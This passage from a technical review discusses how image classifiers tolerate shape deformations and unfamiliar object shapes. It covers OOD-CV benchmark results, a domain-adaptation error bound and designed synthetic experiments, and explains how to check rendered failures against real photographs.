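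The model does not explain the denominator, which is the response to noise. Its measure of sensitivity to movement instead compares the response with the difference between two unrelated examples, as D_f does. The model therefore accounts for the kind of correlation that was 0.62 on CIFAR-10, rather than the one that was 0.97. Tomasini and Wyart also could not measure tolerance of synonyms in photographs, though they suggest that diffusion models could generate the substitutes.

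### Does more tolerance lower the error?

Comparing finished architectures cannot show whether tolerance itself lowers test error, because a better design might improve both independently. Petrini and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with their random deformations as augmentation, which made it somewhat more tolerant. R_f was low even without any augmentation, so most of the tolerance came from the training images themselves. Petrini reports in the thesis that these deformations gave no lower test error than standard augmentation. Simard's elastic distortions had given lower error than shifts, rotations and skews on handwritten digits, so extra tolerance can help in some settings. *PRIME* (2021) uses the maximum-entropy deformations as one of several augmentations to improve robustness to common image corruptions.

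Comparing two ways of training the same architecture removes some of the confounding. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) makes this comparison for fully connected networks. In one regime the weights adapt to the data, and in the other, called lazy, they barely move from their initial values. The lazy networks were less sensitive to deformations and shifts and classified images better. This supports the link between tolerance and test error, although the two regimes also differ in other ways.

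The 15 architectures included no transformers. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) covers them with a related measure, how fast a model's output changes as an image begins to shift. Across hundreds of pretrained models, those that handled shifts more consistently tended to be more accurate. Transformers were often more consistent than convolutional networks, even though the design of convolutional networks is supposed to guarantee this consistency. The measure does not divide by the response to noise, so fragility to noise cannot explain the result. However, the result concerns shifts rather than bends, and the more consistent models also tended to be larger.

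Three papers from 2026 report the accuracy of transformers with built-in symmetry. In *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, a small model's ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.28% to 74.41% with built-in rotations and to 74.57% with reflections. In *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, fine-tuning pretrained models towards an adjustable degree of rotation symmetry improved accuracy and consistency. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* reports that symmetric models had a clear advantage when trained on 10% of the data and practically none when trained on all of it.

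That last pattern is expected under the original hypothesis, which concerns how few examples a network needs. With enough pictures, a network can learn the tolerance from the data. However, rotations and reflections are a much smaller family than smooth deformations, and a large rotation can change a label. The augmentation experiment is still the closest direct test of small deformations, and it found no advantage over standard methods from the extra tolerance.

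## Synthetic shape tests and real distribution shift

R_f describes how a network responds when photographs similar to its training images are slightly bent. In use, a classifier also encounters shapes that slightly bending a training image would not produce, such as a chair shaped like a hand. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model is trained on and those it later receives. Synthetic tests can supply any number of such shapes, but a failure on a rendered chair matters mainly if the classifier would also fail on a real one.

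### Rare, absent and misnamed shapes

Suppose that a training set contains 1,000 photographs of chairs. In 20 of them, the legs are 30% to 50% longer than average, and no chair has longer legs than that. People start to call the object a bar stool once the legs are 80% longer than average.

Chairs at 40% are rare in the training set, but they exist, so the classifier will probably encounter them. If real chairs vary as the training chairs do, even a total failure in this range would lower accuracy on chairs by only two percentage points, which a good average score could hide. Chairs at 65% are absent from the training set. Ordinary test photographs usually come from the same source, so they don't show whether the classifier fails on these shapes. How much such a failure matters depends on whether these chairs exist where the classifier will be used. At 90%, people no longer call the object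 a chair either, so a classifier that labels it "bar stool" is not making an error.

A tester therefore needs to know how many similar shapes are in the training set and what names people give the test shapes. An old experiment shows that missing shapes can substantially reduce detection performance. In *What Do Deep CNNs Learn About Objects?*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2015) trained object detectors based on AlexNet, a 2012 network, on renderings of 3D models and tested them on real photographs. Mean average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, was 28.9% with realistic surfaces and backgrounds and 30.1% with plain grey objects on white, so realism made little difference. Halving the number of 3D models lowered the score from 28.9% to 23.5%.

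### Photographs of unfamiliar shapes

OOD-CV, the collection by Zhao and colleagues that treats each nuisance factor separately, provides direct evidence about real objects. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged it and added occlusion as a sixth factor. Both versions cover ten classes, including aeroplanes, chairs and trains.

The familiar photographs come from PASCAL3D+, whose annotators matched each object to the most similar of several 3D models and recorded its pose. The researchers used these records to split the photographs so that training and test shapes did not overlap. They then searched the web, using queries such as "car+hotdog", for more objects that were unusual in only one way. Three annotators also removed training photographs that looked too much like the test ones. For classification, the researchers cropped each photograph to the object. OOD-CV-v2 has 2,250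 test pictures of unfamiliar shapes.

The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on OOD-CV-v2 with ordinary training and with three kinds of augmentation. Style transfer gives training images artistic textures, AugMix blends an image with altered versions of itself, and PixMix blends it with abstract patterns.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Style transfer | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
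| Familiar photographs | 83.9 | 81.2 | 84.5 | 85.3 |
| Unfamiliar shape | 68.7 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| Unfamiliar pose | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| Unfamiliar texture | 67.6 | 68.3 | 67.1 | 67.9 |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | 65.1 | 63.4 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| Unfamiliar weather | 71.5 | 69.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| Occlusion | 58.5 | 56.7 | 59.7 | 59.8 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 15.2 points on unfamiliar shapes, 7.8 on unfamiliar poses and 18.8 on unfamiliar surroundings. In the original OOD-CV, the same architecture lost 12.0 points to shape, 11.4 to pose and 6.5 to surroundings. Surroundings went from the least harmful of the three factors to the most harmful when the photographs changed. The losses depend on how unusual the collected pictures are, and the factors have no common unit, so the table does not show that ResNet-50 is more sensitive to shape than to pose.

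The two sets of pictures also differ in their mix of classes. Chairs and aeroplanes make up 47% of the shape pictures but 11% of the familiar ones, while trains, buses and boats make up 16% of the shape pictures and 52% of the familiar ones. If chairs are harder to classify than trains, comparing the sets class by class would remove some of the 15.2-point difference.

The test shapes are also "unfamiliar" only in a limited sense. The division keeps them out of the 8,532 photographs that the researchers used for the last stage of training, but they had already pretrained the networks on ImageNet. PASCAL3D+ draws partly on ImageNet, so some of the test shapes may be rare in the network's training as a whole rather than absent from it. The researchers also assume that these conditions would not cause a human observer to misname the shapes. At least two other annotators verified every annotation,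 but confirming a proposed label is easier than naming an object without one.

OOD-CV may not separate its factors well. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs and tested it on pictures to which a diffusion model had added snow, rain or fog in adjustable amounts. Accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, but remained above the 68.4% the network scored on OOD-CV's real weather photographs. Dünkel and colleagues suspect that the real photographs contain other difficulties, such as poor image quality and partly hidden objects.

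The synthetic weather may also have been too mild. People could clearly identify the intended change in 49% of images from the main CNS-Bench dataset at strength 1.5 and 76% at strength 2.0. A gap between synthetic and real accuracy does not show which test is at fault. CNS-Bench cannot resolve this for shape, because it was designed to avoid edits that would greatly change an object's shape.

### Augmentation, architecture and newer models

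*OOD-CV-v2* describes augmentation as slightly harmful for unfamiliar shapes and poses, but its classification results support this only for style transfer, which lowered accuracy on unfamiliar shapes by 3.1 points. AugMix and PixMix raised it by 0.2 and 0.3 points, no more than the variation between training runs. In unfamiliar weather, PixMix raised accuracy by 4.1 points. These methods mostly change a picture's appearance, so the results don't show whether training on reshaped objects would help.

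Changing the architecture made little difference either. MobileNetV3, a smaller network, fell from 79.5% to 64.3% on unfamiliar shapes, the same loss of 15.2 points. Swin-T, a transformer, did slightly better on familiar photographs but lost about as much on unusual ones. The researchers see more promise in networks that represent an object's 3D geometry explicitly. In pose estimation, one such network lost 15.0 points on unfamiliar shapes, while a standard network lost 18.9. *NOVUM* (2023) applies the idea to classifying objects. Its example photographs are ones that its method classified correctly and at least one rival did not, so they cannot show that the method is better on average.

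ResNet-50 dates from 2015, MobileNetV3 from 2019 and Swin-T from 2021, so a loss of 15 points may not describe current models. Later work has mostly used the photographs for other purposes. In *1st Place Solution for ECCV 2022 OOD-CV Challenge Image Classification Track*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2023) adapted their network to the test photographs, so the shapes were no longer new to it. *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?* (2023) turned the photographs into questions for vision-language models, so a wrong answer may come from misreading the question. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) described existing tests of such models on unfamiliar data as limited.

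Researchers who repeated the original test on a current model could no longer assume that a shape was absent from the training data. Developers train these models on huge collections of web pictures, which may include the photographs that Zhao and colleagues found by web search.

### A bound on real error

A theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, connects a classifier's errors on two collections of pictures. Ruiz and colleagues apply it to a simulator and the real world:

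real error ≤ simulated error + d₁ + labelling difference.

Each error is a share of pictures, between 0 and 1. The labelling difference is the average disagreement between the simulator's labels and the real ones for the same pictures. It would be above zero if, for example, the simulator went on labelling a mug "mug" after widening it into a bowl. The distance between the two distributions of pictures is

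d₁ = 2 × the largest value of |P_sim(B) − P_real(B)| over all sets of pictures B,

where P_sim(B) is the probability that a simulated picture belongs to B, and P_real(B) is the same for a real one. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no pictures in common.

The proof goes from simulated to real error in two steps. Replacing the simulator's labels with the real ones changes the error by at most the labelling difference. Replacing the simulated pictures with real ones then changes it by at most d₁, because the pictures that the classifier gets wrong are themselves one of the sets B. (Half of d₁ would be enough for this step.)

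Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulated error is 3% and the labelling difference is 1%. Soft shadows appear in 5% of renderings and 10% of photographs, and the two differ in no other way. Then d₁ = 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, and the real error is at most 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.14, or 14%. If 95% of photographs had soft shadows, d₁ would be 1.8 and the limit would be 184%, which is useless because error can't exceed 100%.

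Actual renderings are probably close to this second case. If any visible trait separates nearly all renderings from nearly all photographs, d₁ is almost 2, even if the trait has no effect on the classifier. Ben-David and colleagues object that d₁ inflates the bound and that nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample. They replace it with a narrower distance, which counts only the sets on which two classifiers of a given type can disagree. Training a classifier to tell renderings from photographs gives an approximation of this distance. Neural networks could probably learn to separate the two, so for them the narrower distance would often be large as well.

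The bound also points in the wrong direction for a tester who has found failures, since it limits how bad the real error can be. Exchanging the roles of simulator and reality gives the converse:

real error ≥ simulated error − d₁ − labelling difference.

With a simulated error of 60%, a distance of 0.10 and a labelling difference of 1%, the real error is at least 49%. If the distance is 1.8 instead, the right side of the inequality is negative, so the failures found in simulation don't imply that the real error is above zero.

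Even a tight bound on average error does not show that a particular failure would occur on real photographs. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 equally likely renderings are identical to real photographs, and that the classifier gets only the remaining one wrong, a chair with a glint that no camera would record. The simulated error is 0.1%, d₁ is 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, and the real error is at most 0.3%. The bound correctly limits the average error, but the one failure has no real counterpart. A worst-case search makes such failures more likely because it selects images for being misclassified, whatever the cause.

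Ruiz and colleagues accept that the bound concerns averages and propose a stronger condition. Each simulator setting should have a matching real setting, and the classifier's loss on the two pictures should differ by less than a small ε with a probability above some high value θ. They give their head-angle check as a case where this holds. But the losses also have to agree at the settings where the classifier fails, and the condition doesn't guarantee this. If losses agree for 95% of settings and the search finds errors at only 1% of them, all those errors could be among the 5% that disagree.

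### Two shape parameters in a designed experiment

Before photographing anything, a tester can use the simulator to find out which parameters matter and why. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes borrowing the statistical methods of agricultural and industrial experiments. The tester names several scene factors, gives each a few levels, and generates pictures according to a plan that balances the levels. For each factor, the analysis then computes

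F = variation in loss between levels ÷ variation in loss within a level.

A large F means that the classifier's loss depends on the factor. Sarkar diagnoses missing coverage if accuracy drops at levels of the factor that were rare or absent in training. If accuracy does not drop at those levels, but the loss still depends on a factor that should be irrelevant to the label, Sarkar diagnoses reliance on that factor. The remedy for missing coverage is more varied training pictures. If the network relies on an irrelevant factor, training it on pairs of pictures that differ only in that factor can teach it to ignore the factor.

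Sarkar trained a network to name simple white shapes using data with two deliberate faults. Each shape appeared only at its own horizontal positions, and the data included only a few of 40 orientations. The analysis detected both faults. Adding 3,000 pictures chosen to correct them raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, but pictures drawn at random from the full range raised it further, to 82.4%. The method is therefore more convincing for diagnosing faults than for choosing training data.

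The loss also depended significantly on the size of the shapes, which Sarkar had not manipulated. By the stated rule, this should count as reliance on an irrelevant factor, but the results do not classify it. The effect may arise only because small shapes are harder to tell apart. The same ambiguity arises for object shape near the border between a mug and a bowl, where people also hesitate, so the analysis needs to compare the classifier's error rates with people's.

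Two shape parameters are enough to show why a tester should not analyse each separately. In this invented example, a program renders a mug at two heights and two widths, with 200 pictures of each combination from the same set of viewpoints:

| Classifier's error (%) | Usual width | 30% wider |
|---|---|---|
| Usual height | 5 | 25 |
| 30% taller | 25 | 5 |

Widening the mug raises the error by 20 points at the usual height and lowers it by 20 points when the mug is taller. The difference between these two effects, 40 points, is the interaction, and its standard error is only about 5 points with this many pictures. The classifier is sensitive to the mug's proportions, which stay the same when both dimensions grow together. Analysing one parameter at a time would miss this, because the average error is 15% at either height and at either width.

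Sarkar's published analysis handles one factor at a time, and Sarkar acknowledges that interactions may need a fuller analysis and larger plans. For five factors at two levels each, Sarkar suggests testing only eight of the 32 combinations, which makes the problem worse because each factor's effect then cannot be separated from the interaction of at least two others. Testing sixteen combinations is enough to avoid this, although some interactions still cannot be separated from each other.

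The check for missing coverage must also use combinations. The training set may contain plenty of tall mugs and wide mugs, but if nearly all the tall ones are also wide, it has few tall narrow mugs, and adding photographs of them would be the natural remedy. If all four combinations of height and width are common in training, and people name them equally easily, the pattern of errors points to an unjustified reliance on proportions.

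Interactions seem to occur in photographs too. In OOD-CV-v2, ResNet-50 lost 15.2 points on photographs with unfamiliar shape and 12.4 on those with unfamiliar weather. On photographs with both, it lost 35.6, which is 8 points more than the sum of the separate losses. It also lost six or seven points more than the sum when shape was combined with texture, surroundings or occlusion. Some of this excess may arise because photographs that are unusual in two ways are also more extreme in each.

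### Matched objects and model rankings

In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) provide the best existing model for a validation by rebuilding rendered scenes with real objects. They obtained 3D models of household objects and a studio room, then searched for positions and orientations at which a ResNet-18 succeeded or failed. For each object, they chose five renderings the network had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. They then arranged the real object in the real room to match each rendering, using a phone app to guide placement, and photographed it. The network was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Half of the chosen renderings were failures, so if the real results had been unrelated to the simulated ones, the expected agreement would have been 50%, whatever the network's real accuracy.

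This is good evidence that failures found in a careful simulation can carry over to photographs. However, the objects varied in pose and position but not in shape, and only one classifier was tested. The study also shows that using one object per class can be misleading. ResNet-18 recognised the rendered bowl in 17.5% of easy views on a white background, but it labelled 84.0% of ImageNet's bowl photographs correctly.

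For the mug experiment, a comparable validation would need several real mugs for each combination of height and width. The tester could 3D-print some, which fixes the proportions exactly, and buy others, which adds natural variation in glaze and handles. The tester would measure and scan each mug so that its photograph and rendering have the same shape parameters. People who had not been told the intended label would name the object in each photograph, so that mugs they call bowls do not count as classifier errors.

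The tester should choose the settings before taking any photographs, and include predicted successes as well as predicted failures. The tester should then report the share of predicted failures that also fail in photographs and the share of predicted successes that also succeed. Failures from a worst-case search should be counted separately, since they are the most likely to depend on a quirk of the renderer. Each mug should also be photographed from several nearby viewpoints, because many of MeshAdv's failures vanished when the camera moved slightly. It would also help to record the setting at which errors begin. If they start at 1.3 times the usual width in renderings and at 1.6 times in photographs, the weakness is real but the simulator gives the wrong range for it.

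A synthetic test meant to help people choose between models must also rank them in the same order as tests on real objects. Comparing rankings by accuracy alone is too lenient, because a generally better model tends to score higher on both kinds of test. Comparing how much accuracy each model loses between usual and altered shapes is more informative. On OOD-CV-v2's unfamiliar shapes, ResNet-50 beats MobileNetV3 by 4.4 points in accuracy, but both models lose the same amount of accuracy relative to usual shapes. The comparison should also cover several strengths of change. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that some rankings changed with strength. When they applied a painting style to images, for instance, one transformer led at low strength but fell behind at high strength.

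Models will not rank in exactly the same order on two sets of real mugs, so the tester needs a second real set as a baseline for judging the renderings. If the rankings of ten models on the two real sets have a correlation of 0.80, renderings that reach 0.75 with a real set are nearly as useful as another set of mugs, but renderings that reach 0.30 are a poor basis for choosing a model.
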